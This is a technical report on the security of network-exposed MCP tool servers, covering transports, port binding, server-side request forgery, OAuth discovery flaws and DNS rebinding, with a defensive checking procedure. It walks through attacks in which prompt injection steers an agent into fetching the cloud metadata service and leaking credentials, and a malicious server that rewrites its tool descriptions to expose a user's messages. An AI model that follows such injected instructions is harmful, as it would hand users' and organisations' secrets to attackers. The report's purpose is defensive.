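# Security of network-exposed tool servers for AI agents: request forgery, session hijacking and the choice of transport

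## Tool servers, their transports and what a listening port changes

A tool server is a program that gives an AI agent functions to call, such as looking up a train, querying a database or fetching a web page. The agent is a language model inside an application. The model can only produce text, so another program has to carry out its requests and return the results. Agents and tool servers usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. The protocol's July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits.

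A tool server can run as a child process of the application that uses it, or as a network service that waits for connections. The tool's code can be identical in both cases, but who can communicate with the server differs. Session hijacking and attacks from web pages depend on that difference, but it mostly doesn't affect request forgery, in which an attacker makes a program contact an address the attacker chooses.

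### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application the user sees, such as a chat program or code editor. It creates one client for each tool server, a component that connects only to that server. The server offers tools and sometimes data and ready-made prompts. Under the design principles on the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the host keeps the conversation history and enforces consent, while a server receives only the context it needs and cannot "see into" other servers.

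The client and server exchange messages using JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function in another program by sending it JSON, a text format of named fields. A request names a method and includes an identifier, which the response repeats so that the client can match the two.

A tool call begins before the user has asked for anything. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host puts this list into the text that the model reads. When the user then asks for the next train to York, the model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and the client turns that choice into a message. Without the version fields that every request must now also carry, it looks like this:

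```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_trains",
            "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "York"}}}
```

The server runs the function and answers:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
            "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "14:05, platform 3"}]}}
```

The host passes the result to the model, which writes its reply or calls another tool. If the function fails, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says the error text should also go to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The server therefore supplies much of what the model reads, including tool descriptions, results and error messages.

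A tool call may not involve the user at all. The Model Context Protocol tools page describes MCP tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but a host that runs every call without asking can still conform to the protocol.

### Three transports

A transport is the channel that carries these messages. A message means the same on every transport, because Model Context Protocol's *Overview* of transports defines each one only as a way of framing and delivering messages.

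The local transport is called stdio, after the standard input and standard output that an operating system gives every program. The client starts the server as a child process and writes one message per line to the server's standard input, and the server writes its responses to standard output. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now looks after MCP, describes the protocol's original setting as a single AI application communicating with a local server process.

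HTTP+SSE was the networked transport of the first revision. The client opens a stream of server-sent events, an ordinary web response that the server keeps open to push messages to the client. The server also uses that stream to send the client a separate address, where the client posts its own messages.

Streamable HTTP replaced it in March 2025. The client sends each message as an HTTP POST to the server's single address, and the server answers with one JSON object or a stream. As first specified in Model Context Protocol (2025), the server could also issue a session ID, a value that tied later requests to the opening handshake.

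MCP names its revisions by date. Four of them matter for the transports:

| Revision | Networked transport | How messages travel |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | HTTP+SSE | Event stream at one address, POST to another |
| 2025-03-26 | Streamable HTTP | POST and GET at one address, optional session ID |
| 2025-11-25 | Streamable HTTP | As before; the last revision with sessions |
| 2026-07-28 | Streamable HTTP | POST only; no handshake and no session ID |

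All four include stdio. A further revision, in June 2025, added a version header and tightened authorization. The maintainers formally deprecated the old HTTP+SSE transport in July 2026 but gave its users a year to move. Up to the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Transports* page said clients should support stdio "whenever possible". The 2026 overview of transports omits that sentence.

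### What a listening port is

To accept network connections, a program reserves a port, a number the operating system uses to distinguish that program's traffic from that of other programs on the machine. The program also specifies which of the machine's addresses to listen on, which is called binding.

A laptop typically has several addresses. Its Wi-Fi interface has one, a cable or company VPN may add another, and there is always the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which refers to the machine itself. A server that binds to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. One that binds to 0.0.0.0 listens on every address the machine has, so it also accepts connections from any other device whose traffic can reach it. On café Wi-Fi, that may include other customers' devices. On a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, it includes any device on the internet.

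The difference in the source code is at most a few characters. An advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database describes a simple example of the mistake in dbt-core, a data-engineering program that is not a tool server. Its documentation server passed an empty string as the address to listen on. Python treats an empty string as 0.0.0.0, so pages meant for the developer's own machine were available on every network the machine had joined.

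The same mistake occurs in tool servers. The security company Backslash Security found hundreds of MCP servers that explicitly bind to 0.0.0.0, and called the weakness "NeighborJack". Virtualization Review's *MCP Servers Hit by NeighborJack Vulnerability and More* (2025) puts the sample at more than 7,000. These servers would accept a connection from another machine on the same network unless a firewall on the laptop, or a guest network that isolates its users, blocked it. The count is therefore a better measure of careless configuration than of harm.

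### Who can send the server a message

Over stdio, a server doesn't need to check who sent a message, because the client that started the process holds the other end of the channel and there is no port for anyone else on the network to connect to. This protection comes from the channel, not from the message format. According to the Model Context Protocol stdio page, the same line-by-line messages work unchanged over a TCP connection. A server that reads them from one has a listening port, like any other network server.

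Once a server listens on a port, the operating system delivers whatever arrives there. The message body doesn't reliably identify the sender. Since July 2026 each request should include a client name and version, but the client supplies these itself, so an attacker can copy them. Unless the server requires and checks a credential, a `tools/call` from a stranger looks the same as one from the user's own agent.

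Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, conclude that a stdio server stays inside the host's trust boundary, whereas an HTTP server takes on the security duties of any web application. They also showed that strangers can easily find such HTTP servers. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index machines on the internet, sent each an MCP handshake, and got a valid response from 7,973. Of those, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication.

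For servers that do listen on a port, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page requires a check of the Origin header, in which a browser names the website behind a request. It also recommends that servers authenticate every connection and, when running locally, bind to 127.0.0.1 rather than 0.0.0.0. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024) page, which covers the older HTTP+SSE transport, contains the same requirement and recommendations.

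### Four attackers

Each of these precautions stops only some attackers. Four kinds of attacker account for most of what can go wrong, and they differ in what they can send and where they can send it.

A stranger on the network can send any HTTP request to the server's port, including a well-formed tool call with any arguments. The attacker needs a route to the port and, if the server authenticates requests, a credential. Binding the server to loopback removes that route, and a stdio server has no listening port.

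A web page can get past the loopback restriction because the browser runs on the user's machine. When the user opens a hostile site, its scripts can make the browser send requests to 127.0.0.1 or to other devices on the local network. The browser limits what these scripts may send and how much of the response they may read. DNS rebinding can get around those limits by switching a domain name from the attacker's machine to the user's between two look-ups, which is why the Origin check is mandatory. The page can reach only programs that listen on a port, so it cannot reach a plain stdio server.

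In prompt injection, an attacker steers the model by leaving instructions where it will read them, such as in an email, a web page or a comment on code, without connecting to the server. If the model follows them, the user's own client sends the resulting tool call over the proper channel with valid credentials. The attacker can therefore influence the arguments of any tool the host has connected, on any transport. Origin checks and authentication don't stop such a call, but a user who reads the arguments before approving it can, which is why the tools page recommends that clients show them.

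A malicious tool server reaches the client through a connection that the user set up. It sends the client tool descriptions and results, which the model reads, and in some login procedures also web addresses, which the client fetches. A malicious server that runs over stdio hardly needs to send any of these to do harm. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

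Such a server can also act through other servers connected to the same client. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration against the messaging service WhatsApp, in which researchers connected a malicious server to the same client as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and changed it after the second use, and the new description led the client to expose the user's messages. MCP keeps servers separate, and these two did not communicate, but the model reads the descriptions and results from both in the same text. The demonstration does not show how common malicious servers are. Backslash Security found many careless servers but none that were obviously malicious.

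### Inbound exposure and outbound reach

Inbound exposure is the set of parties that can open a connection to the server. Outbound reach is the set of machines the server can contact while it runs a tool. Discussions of MCP security often use "exposed" for both, although a defence against one does little against the other.

Suppose a server with a tool that fetches web pages runs over stdio on a machine in a company's cloud. It has no port, so nobody can connect to it over the network, but it may be able to reach the company's internal services and the metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a cloud machine can obtain that machine's credentials. An attacker whose text steers the model only needs to get it to pass one of those addresses to the tool. By contrast, anybody on the network can call a server that listens on 0.0.0.0, but if that server only converts units and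 its code has no other flaw, callers can obtain only unit conversions.

The fetching server is a real example. A draft submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, collects public reports about a server in MCP's own repository that passed a URL from the tool's arguments to its HTTP library without checking which machine the address led to.

Operators need a firewall and the precautions already listed (a loopback address, an Origin check and authentication) to limit inbound exposure. To limit outbound reach, they need to check the destination of each request and send all outgoing traffic through an egress proxy, a relay that refuses forbidden addresses. The NSA's guidance recommends that organisations scan their own networks for MCP servers that answer without a login, and put a filtering proxy between the MCP environment and everything outside it.

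Clients also make outbound requests, which an attacker can misdirect. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious server that responds to a connection attempt with the address of a supposed login document. The address actually leads to the metadata service, and a client that follows it without checking sends the request from inside its own network. The attacker doesn't need to connect to the client, because the client connects to the malicious server.

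## How request forgery works against tool servers and their clients

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an old flaw in web applications. Tool servers are prone to it because many of them exist to fetch things. MCP clients can have it too, because they look up several addresses while logging in to a server.

### From a tool argument to the machine's credentials

A tool that turns a web page into plain text for the model might take a URL as its only argument, which the server passes to an HTTP library. The library opens a connection from the server's machine. If that machine is inside a company's network, the request starts behind the firewall, and internal services will usually treat it like the company's other traffic.

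On a cloud machine, the most valuable target for a forged request is usually the metadata service, at 169.254.169.254. It issues temporary keys for the storage, databases and other services the machine is allowed to use, so developers don't have to store passwords on it. Only the machine itself can reach that address. In IMDSv1, the older version of Amazon's service, this restriction is the only protection, and the service answers any plain GET request.

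An attacker who controls the URL argument can obtain the keys in four steps:

1. The tool call arrives with the metadata service's address as its URL.
2. The server doesn't check the destination, and its HTTP library sends a GET request there.
3. The metadata service returns the name of the machine's role. A second call that includes this name returns the temporary keys.
4. The server puts the response into the tool result, as it would with any web page.

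GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), an advisory on a server called auth-fetch-mcp, describes this attack, in which the tool response includes the keys. An attacker can typically use them from another machine until they expire. The advisory also covers requests to private address ranges, which reveal what else runs on the network, and requests to loopback, where developers often run services without a password.

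Newer metadata services are harder to abuse. Amazon's IMDSv2 requires a program to get a token with a PUT request and then send it in a header with every later request. A tool that can only send plain GET requests can't do this. Google's and Microsoft's services also require a special header. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* covers MarkItDown, a Microsoft server that fetched any web or file address. It ties the theft of AWS keys to machines that still use IMDSv1, because IMDSv1 doesn't require a token. Many internal web pages and databases have no comparable protection, so the flaw matters even where the metadata service is well configured.

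### How an outsider chooses the address

In the simplest attack, the attacker calls the tool directly. The security company CloudSEK describes an MCP server that required no credentials, so any outsider could list its tools and call one that downloaded audio from an arbitrary URL. Tenable, another security company, found that unauthenticated callers could make the hosted Microsoft Learn MCP Server send arbitrary HTTP requests. Because the attacker receives the tool result, they can read whatever the forged request returned.

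With prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to connect to the server, so the attack works even against a stdio server. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to open an internal address and include its contents in the summary. If the model follows the instruction, it writes the address into the tool's URL argument. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's layout either, because the large cloud providers all use the same metadata address.

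The IETF draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) attributes the problem to server developers' mistaken assumption that arguments come from an authorised host that has vetted them. The arguments actually come from a model that anyone can influence by writing something it reads.

An attacker who uses prompt injection still has to retrieve the response. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in mcp-webresearch (CVE-2026-65056)* (2026) describes a server that fetches pages with a real browser. The server checked the protocol of each URL but did not block private IP addresses, so internal content, including credentials, could end up in the model's context. The model would then have to send that content to the attacker, for example in a message or in the address of a page it fetches from the attacker's website. The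 model may refuse either the original fetch or this second step, and a user who reads the tool calls may notice them. An open server that the attacker can call directly is therefore a more reliable target.

Some forged requests do damage even if the attacker never sees a response, because an internal service may act on the request itself. A server that controls a browser adds another risk if it runs with the user's own browser profile, because a forged visit could then use the accounts the user is logged in to. Syed's draft cites a public report about Microsoft's Playwright server, which may run this way.

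#### Addresses in HTTP headers

Some servers take the address from an HTTP header instead of a tool argument. One is mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Atlassian's Jira and Confluence and used a header to decide which Atlassian site to contact. Pluto Security found this flaw (CVE-2026-27826, rated 8.2 out of 10) and another that let an attacker write files, then combined the two to run its own code on a developer's machine. According to Bishop Fox, the server listened on 0.0.0.0 by default and required no authentication, so anyone on the same network could set the header. Version 0.17.0 fixes both flaws.

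The n8n-mcp server, which connects agents to the automation tool n8n, had a similar flaw, but exploiting it required a valid token. GitLab's *GHSA-4ggg-h7ph-26qr* (2026) identifies installations shared by several customers as the main ones at risk. A customer could use the header to make the server contact the operator's metadata service, then read the response.

Only networked servers have this variant, because messages over stdio carry no HTTP headers. A developer who moves a server from stdio to HTTP and uses headers to configure it for each request can therefore introduce a request-forgery flaw that the local version didn't have.

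### The reports of 2026

The technology journalist Stanciuc (October 2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed request forgery in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who also wrote the IETF draft, had reported all five flaws.

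The Google case is the best documented. Google published the vulnerability record, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), as CVE-2026-14540. The flaw is in a general-purpose component for calling web services in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The attacker needs to supply only a path on a web service that the operator has already chosen. The toolbox cleaned this input, but its HTTP client followed redirects without restriction and never checked the IP address it was about to contact. A crafted path could make the web service respond with a redirect, which the client would then follow to an internal machine.

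The record names "a malicious data-driven prompt" as one way to supply the path and credits Mohiuddin with the discovery. According to Stanciuc, Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.

Google assigned the severity rating of 8.0. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had no score of its own when Google published the record, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026). A page from the aggregator exploitDog, *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), gives a score of 6.1 and lists NVD as its source. The two scores use different versions of the rating system, so the gap doesn't measure a disagreement about severity. Neither score reflects actual attacks, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on the day the flaw became public.

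For the other four cases, Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account:

- JPMorgan's server searches documentation and had two tools that fetched content. One checked domains against a list of permitted ones, while the other fetched any URL. Mohiuddin wrote that the bank's disclosure team confirmed the finding, which is of medium severity, and deployed a fix.
- Weaviate restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own API hosts. Here the attacker would misuse a setting, not a page to fetch.
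- DINUM's official server for France's open-data platform fetched URLs that came with the platform's data. An address of this kind could reach the server without the model choosing it.
- Tangerang fixed a flaw of the same type.

Mohiuddin also says five US federal servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still have open findings. His record with Google makes the other reports credible, but outsiders can't check their severity or the affected versions as easily as in the Google case.

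Many of the flawed servers checked addresses, but the checks had gaps. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026), the mcp-searxng server compared the text of each hostname with a list of forbidden names but never looked up which machine the hostname pointed to. Fluid Attacks' *Server-side request forgery (SSRF) In n8n-mcp* describes a filter in n8n-mcp that some parts of the program bypassed.

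| Server | What it checked | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-webresearch | The protocol of the URL | Private IP addresses |
| mcp-searxng | The text of the hostname | Names that point to private addresses |
| Google's MCP Toolbox | The path in the tool argument | Redirects to other machines |
| JPMorgan's documentation server | The domain, in one of two tools | Any URL, in the other tool |
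| n8n-mcp | Requests that passed through its filter | Webhook and API requests that avoided it |

The most recent case is similar. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, rates a flaw in mcp-fetch-server at 9.2. The flaw is in the two functions that validate URLs and IP addresses, so the developer had tried to prevent this attack. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw, and OffSeq knows of no exploitation.

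### Is the flaw structural?

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the problem comes from how people build MCP servers, not from one team's carelessness. He predicted that, if this were true, teams that share neither code nor an owner would all produce it. After the five fixes, he considered the prediction confirmed.

Other people's findings also suggest this. *From Azure SSRF to RSAC Stage* (Dumbris, 2026) discusses a request-forgery flaw rated 8.8 that Microsoft disclosed in its Azure MCP Server in March 2026, two months before the prediction. The smaller servers in the table come from several unrelated developers.

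But the prediction was likely to hold, because Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw and the five fixes count only servers where he found it. Without the number of servers he examined and found sound, the fixes don't show how often teams make the mistake. Unrelated teams also produce the same flaw outside MCP. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes one in a toolkit for building chat applications. The toolkit fetched file URLs supplied by the user's chat program and passed the contents to the model, so internal data could appear in a reply. Version 1.0.1 blocks internal addresses.

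*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, treats request forgery as a traditional web vulnerability caused by insecure server code. It contrasts request forgery with threats such as poisoned tool descriptions, which depend on a model choosing tools by reading text.

The JPMorgan case also counts against a strong version of the claim. Mohiuddin himself reports that the bank had copied its server from an Amazon project that never fetched URLs supplied by the caller. The protocol didn't require anyone to add that feature. A server that contacts only destinations fixed by its developer doesn't have this problem if it also controls redirects.

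MCP makes it normal for a tool to take an address from a model, which may have taken it from text written by a stranger. The input looks trustworthy because it reaches the tool server from the company's own agent, whereas the developer of an ordinary web application can see that a form field contains whatever a visitor typed.

On balance, MCP makes this mistake easy to commit but not inevitable. Its official security best practices define request forgery as an attack on clients, and their advice covers only the addresses that clients look up during login, not those in tool arguments. The specification does make the Origin check mandatory for networked servers, so Syed's draft is wrong to state that it has no normative security requirements.

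### How common it is

The most detailed count comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit of servers on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla ran automated attacks against 414 of them and lists request forgery for 29 (7%).

If a tool accepted a URL, the program tested it by calling it with the addresses of Amazon's and Google's metadata services, and with an address that Padilla controlled. The program counted the flaw as confirmed if the response contained text typical of a metadata service or if the call took at least five seconds longer than a comparison call to the same tool.

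Padilla illustrates the timing test with epwforge, a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any URL. Calling it with the metadata address took 11.9 seconds, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and that cloud credentials were therefore accessible.

The measurement doesn't support that conclusion. A metadata service normally answers within milliseconds. A delay of almost 12 seconds looks more like a connection attempt that timed out, as happens when the machine has no metadata service or a firewall silently drops the request. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, and so that its own code didn't block the address, but it doesn't show that anything answered.

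The baseline is also unclear. Padilla describes it in one place as calls to non-routable destinations, which no machine can reach, and in another as benign requests. If the requests were benign, 0.3 seconds is the time a successful fetch takes, and the comparison can't distinguish a slow answer from a time-out. If the destinations were non-routable, those calls failed quickly while the call to the metadata address hung, which doesn't show whether anything was at that address. A call to an unused address in the same range as the metadata service would have been a better comparison, because an equally long delay there would have shown that the service wasn't the cause.

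Padilla deliberately retrieved no metadata content, which was the right way to treat a stranger's server but leaves no direct evidence of whether any credentials were exposed. The narrower finding that epwforge fetched arbitrary URLs without checking their domain is sound, and this was a real flaw even if no credentials were within reach. The fix was a list of approved domains.

These doubts carry over to the 29 servers, because Padilla doesn't separate those that returned metadata text from those that were merely slow. Padilla manually verified 68 vulnerabilities of all types, but the audit's categories add up to 275 findings even without the authentication ones. Many of the 275 must be unverified, and Padilla asks readers to treat such counts as estimates. However, the 29 are counted out of all audited servers, including those with no tool that accepts a URL, so the proportion must be higher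 among servers that do fetch URLs.

A much larger figure comes from the security company BlueRock, which scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and classed 36.7% as potentially vulnerable to request forgery, according to the security blog Elusive Thoughts (2026). People often drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the figure. CloudSEK, for example, gives it as the share of servers that are vulnerable. A server can count as potentially vulnerable if it fetches addresses without an obvious restriction. Whether anyone can exploit it also depends on who can influence the address, what the machine can reach and whether a firewall or proxy blocks the request.

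Far fewer flaws may be confirmed than suspected. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI-assisted search of more than 19,000 MCP repositories, only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. The company estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw of any type, and most of the confirmed flaws were not request forgery. The 4.1% shouldn't be applied to BlueRock's figure, because the two companies used different methods, but it is a good reason not to read 36.7% as the rate of exploitable servers.

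CyberneticsPlus (2026), which makes a scanner for MCP servers, tested 100 servers it selected from public lists and package registries. It reports 15 confirmed vulnerabilities. Request forgery was the most common type, accounting for 7 of them.

| Count | Sample | Request forgery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock, as Elusive Thoughts reports it | More than 7,000 servers | 36.7% | Potentially vulnerable |
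| Padilla | 414 servers on the public internet | 29 servers (7%) | Positive in an automated test, partly verified at most |
| CyberneticsPlus | 100 servers from public lists | 7 findings | Confirmed, according to the company |

The two smaller studies tested running servers, and both found rates of about 7%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one sampled deployed servers and the other sampled software packages, and both numbers are small. Still, 7% is a better starting estimate than 36.7% for the share of servers with a flaw that a tester can trigger. Larger totals that cover every type of flaw can't be used as a rate of request forgery. For example, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports 253 verified vulnerabilities of all types on 118 servers.

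None of these figures counts attacks. The clearest evidence of criminal use comes from outside MCP. In August, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were exploiting request forgery in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning models, to steal credentials and other secrets. MLflow isn't a tool server, but a tool that fetches URLs from a cloud machine gives an attacker much the same opportunity.

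### When the client makes the request

The second path starts with the client and exploits the procedure the client uses to find out how to log in to a server. It requires no tool call or model.

MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard by which a user grants a client a limited access token. The client doesn't know in advance which service issues tokens for a given server, so it follows a chain of addresses:

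1. The client connects without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and supplies a `resource_metadata` URL.
2. The client fetches the document at that URL. The document lists `authorization_servers`, the services that can issue a token.
3. The client fetches a description of one of these services, which contains an `authorization_endpoint` and a `token_endpoint`.
4. The client opens the first of these addresses in the user's browser, where the user approves the access. It then sends a POST request to the second to collect the token.

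A malicious server controls the first address and, through it, can control all the others, so it can make any of them an internal address. The requests in steps 2 and 3 only read data. The POST request in step 4 is potentially worse because, as Model Context Protocol warns, it can trigger changes in an internal service.

Belt, in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, examined the official Python and TypeScript development kits, which many clients depend on. Both fetched the `resource_metadata` URL without checking that it belonged to the server. The Python kit checked that the document matched the server, but only after it had sent the request and received the document. In Belt's demonstration, a client configured for one local address contacted another as soon as it tried to connect, without the user calling a tool or approving a login.

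Belt reported this to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. No fix was public when Belt published the findings. Belt proposes that clients refuse a `resource_metadata` URL on a different host from the server. This would stop the first forged request but not the next one, although Belt claims it blocks every variant. A malicious server can host a valid document at its own address and name an internal machine in the document's `authorization_servers` list. Clients can't apply the same rule to that list because many legitimate servers use another company's login service.

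This path usually gives the attacker less than a vulnerable tool does. The internal service's response goes to the client, not to the malicious server, so the attacker can't see it directly. They may learn from an error message or the client's next request whether something exists at an address. Belt notes that credentials could also end up in the client's debug logs, but the attacker would need access to those logs. Model Context Protocol's guidance lists stolen cloud credentials among the risks, which applies to clients that in some way reveal what they received.

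Published advisories confirm that request forgery affects real clients. Corgea's *Spring AI MCP Security* covers CVE-2026-45609, a flaw in a security library for the Java framework Spring. The library fetched login addresses supplied by MCP servers and authorization servers without checking whether those addresses were internal. The flaw affected only installations with Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register itself with a login service it hasn't used before. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41691* gives 0.1.9 as the fixed version and recommends that those who can't update add a URL filter to the component that makes the requests.

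Misdirected login addresses can do other kinds of damage. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that could let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and obtain the credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK fix it. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier case, CVE-2025-6514, in which a malicious server could use a crafted `authorization_endpoint` to run commands on the machine of anyone using the mcp-remote client.

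### Why hosted clients risk more than desktop ones

The consequences of a forged request depend on where the client runs. A desktop client runs on the user's own computer. A hosted client runs on the provider's machines as part of an online service, such as an agent platform that customers use through a website.

A forged request from a laptop can reach programs on loopback, the home router or, through a VPN, the employer's internal services. It has only one user's network access, and a laptop normally has no metadata service. A hosted client often runs on a cloud machine that has a metadata service and a connection to the provider's internal systems, which may hold many customers' data.

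A hosted service that lets customers connect their own servers is also easier to attack than a desktop client. To attack a desktop client, the attacker has to persuade someone to add a malicious server. With the hosted service, the attacker can open an account, enter the malicious server's address and wait for the provider's machines to contact it. They can then try one internal address after another and compare the error messages and response times.

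The Model Context Protocol's guidance draws the same distinction. It requires clients "deployed to a server" to consider request forgery and take appropriate measures. For clients in general, it only recommends specific steps, such as blocking private address ranges and checking redirects. The distinction depends on where the client runs, so a code editor's agent on a rented cloud machine has the risks of a hosted client, even though other developers run the same software on their laptops.

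### Client ID Metadata Documents

Authorization servers can face the same problem when a client supplies the address they fetch. Since the November 2025 revision, MCP has supported Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a client identify itself to an authorization server without registering first. The client uses a web address as its ID, and the authorization server fetches a document from that address to learn the client's name and where to send the user after login.

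The authorization server therefore fetches a URL that an unknown party supplied. Anyone who can start a login can give an address inside the authorization server's network as their client's ID. If the server doesn't check the destination, it sends the request there. This is also request forgery, and the machine at risk belongs to the organisation that issues the tokens.

The format limits the attacker somewhat. The ID has to be an HTTPS address, whereas cloud metadata services normally use plain HTTP, so a direct request to 169.254.169.254 should fail. An authorization server that follows redirects could lose this protection, because the attacker's HTTPS page could redirect it to a plain HTTP address. The server also uses the response only if it is a valid client document, so the attacker would usually learn only whether an address responds and how quickly. This risk is inferred from how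 the mechanism works, not from a reported attack. Dynamic Client Registration doesn't require this fetch, because the client sends its details directly. An operator who switches to the newer method therefore needs to add outbound checks to a server that may not have needed them before.

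## How to stop forged requests

Request forgery works only if a program opens a connection to an address that an outsider influenced. Developers can therefore use the same procedure to check tool arguments, login addresses and client ID documents. Published flaws show that almost every step of this procedure is easy to get wrong, so operators also need controls outside the program.

### The checking procedure

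A program that fetches an address it didn't choose should go through six steps:

1. Parse the URL once, with a standard library, and use the scheme, hostname and port from the result in every later step.
2. Refuse any scheme other than HTTP and HTTPS. A `file://` address, for example, makes some libraries read a file from the server's own disk.
3. Look up the hostname and collect every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the answer. Refuse the request if there are none.
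4. Refuse the request if any of those addresses is private, loopback, link-local or reserved.
5. Connect to one of the addresses that passed, without looking up the name again.
6. If the response is a redirect, start again at step 1 with the new address, and give up after a few redirects.

Step 3 collects all the addresses because a name can have several, and an HTTP library may use any of them. If a program checks only IPv4, an attacker can give a name a harmless IPv4 address and an internal IPv6 one.

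Step 5 usually takes the most work, because HTTP libraries normally accept a hostname and look up its address themselves. The developer has to replace that look-up with a function that returns the checked address. Putting the address in the URL instead of the hostname often fails, because a website's certificate is issued for its hostname, and a machine that hosts several sites uses the hostname to choose between them.

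For login addresses, the Model Context Protocol recommends a stricter version of step 2, in which production clients accept only HTTPS. A general browsing tool can't easily apply this rule, because some websites still offer only plain HTTP.

Step 4 needs a list of address ranges. The number after each slash is how many leading bits stay fixed, so 127.0.0.0/8 covers every address that starts with 127.

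| Range | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 and ::1 | Loopback |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16 | Private IPv4 networks |
| fc00::/7 | Private IPv6 networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16 and fe80::/10 | Link-local addresses, including the usual metadata service |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Shared space inside internet providers' networks and some VPNs |
| 0.0.0.0/8 and :: | "This machine" or no particular address; some systems treat 0.0.0.0 as loopback |
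| 224.0.0.0/4 and ff00::/8 | Multicast, which addresses many machines at once |
| 240.0.0.0/4 | Reserved |

The Model Context Protocol guidance lists only the ranges in the first four rows. Codeep's *v3.3.3* (2026), the release notes of a coding agent, describes adding the shared, multicast and reserved ranges to the agent's filter. The shared range matters because it contains the addresses that the VPN service Tailscale gives its users' machines. It also contains Alibaba Cloud's metadata service, at 100.100.100.200, but not those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

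Developers who copy such a list by hand can easily leave something out. According to GCVE (2026), the agent program OpenClaw failed to block four special-use IPv6 ranges until version 2026.3.28. It's safer to accept only addresses that a maintained library classes as public, because ranges the developer has never heard of are then rejected by default.

### DNS rebinding

A program can complete the first four steps correctly and still contact the metadata service, because the owner of a domain decides what each look-up returns. Suppose a model calls a fetching tool with `http://pages.example/`. The attacker owns that domain and runs the DNS server that answers for it. That server marks each answer as valid for zero seconds, so that other machines don't store it, and changes the answer after the first look-up. In this example, 203.0.113.10 stands in for an ordinary public address:

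| | Server that checks the name, then fetches by name | Server that connects to the checked address |
|---|---|---|
| First look-up | 203.0.113.10 | 203.0.113.10 |
| Range check | Passes | Passes |
| Second look-up, by the HTTP library | 169.254.169.254 | None |
| Connection | The metadata service | 203.0.113.10, the attacker's own web server |

Step 4 can't catch this attack, because the address was harmless when the program checked it. Step 5 stops it, because the program makes no second look-up for the attacker to answer. The request goes to the attacker's public web server, which the attacker could already reach.

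The program can also run the range check as it connects, on the address the HTTP library is about to use. In the example, it would find 169.254.169.254 and refuse to connect. Syed's draft requires servers to check at this point rather than when they parse the URL. Both designs work because the program checks the same address it connects to.

Requiring HTTPS would also have protected the credentials in this example, because the metadata service has no certificate for `pages.example`. But the program would still have opened a connection to an internal machine, and the attacker could learn from the error or delay whether anything was listening there.

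### Redirects

A redirect gives the program a new URL, which needs the same checks as the original. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically, so a developer may not notice that only the first URL is being checked.

Codeep had this flaw until September 2026. Its `fetch_url` tool checked the address the model requested, then let curl, the download program, follow redirects without checking them. A public page could redirect curl to loopback, the metadata service or a machine on the user's network, and the tool returned the response to the model. The agent ran this tool without asking the user, so a prompt injection in a file or web page was enough to start the attack. Codeep now follows redirects itself. It checks each address before requesting it, connects to the address it checked, and allows 30 seconds for the whole chain.

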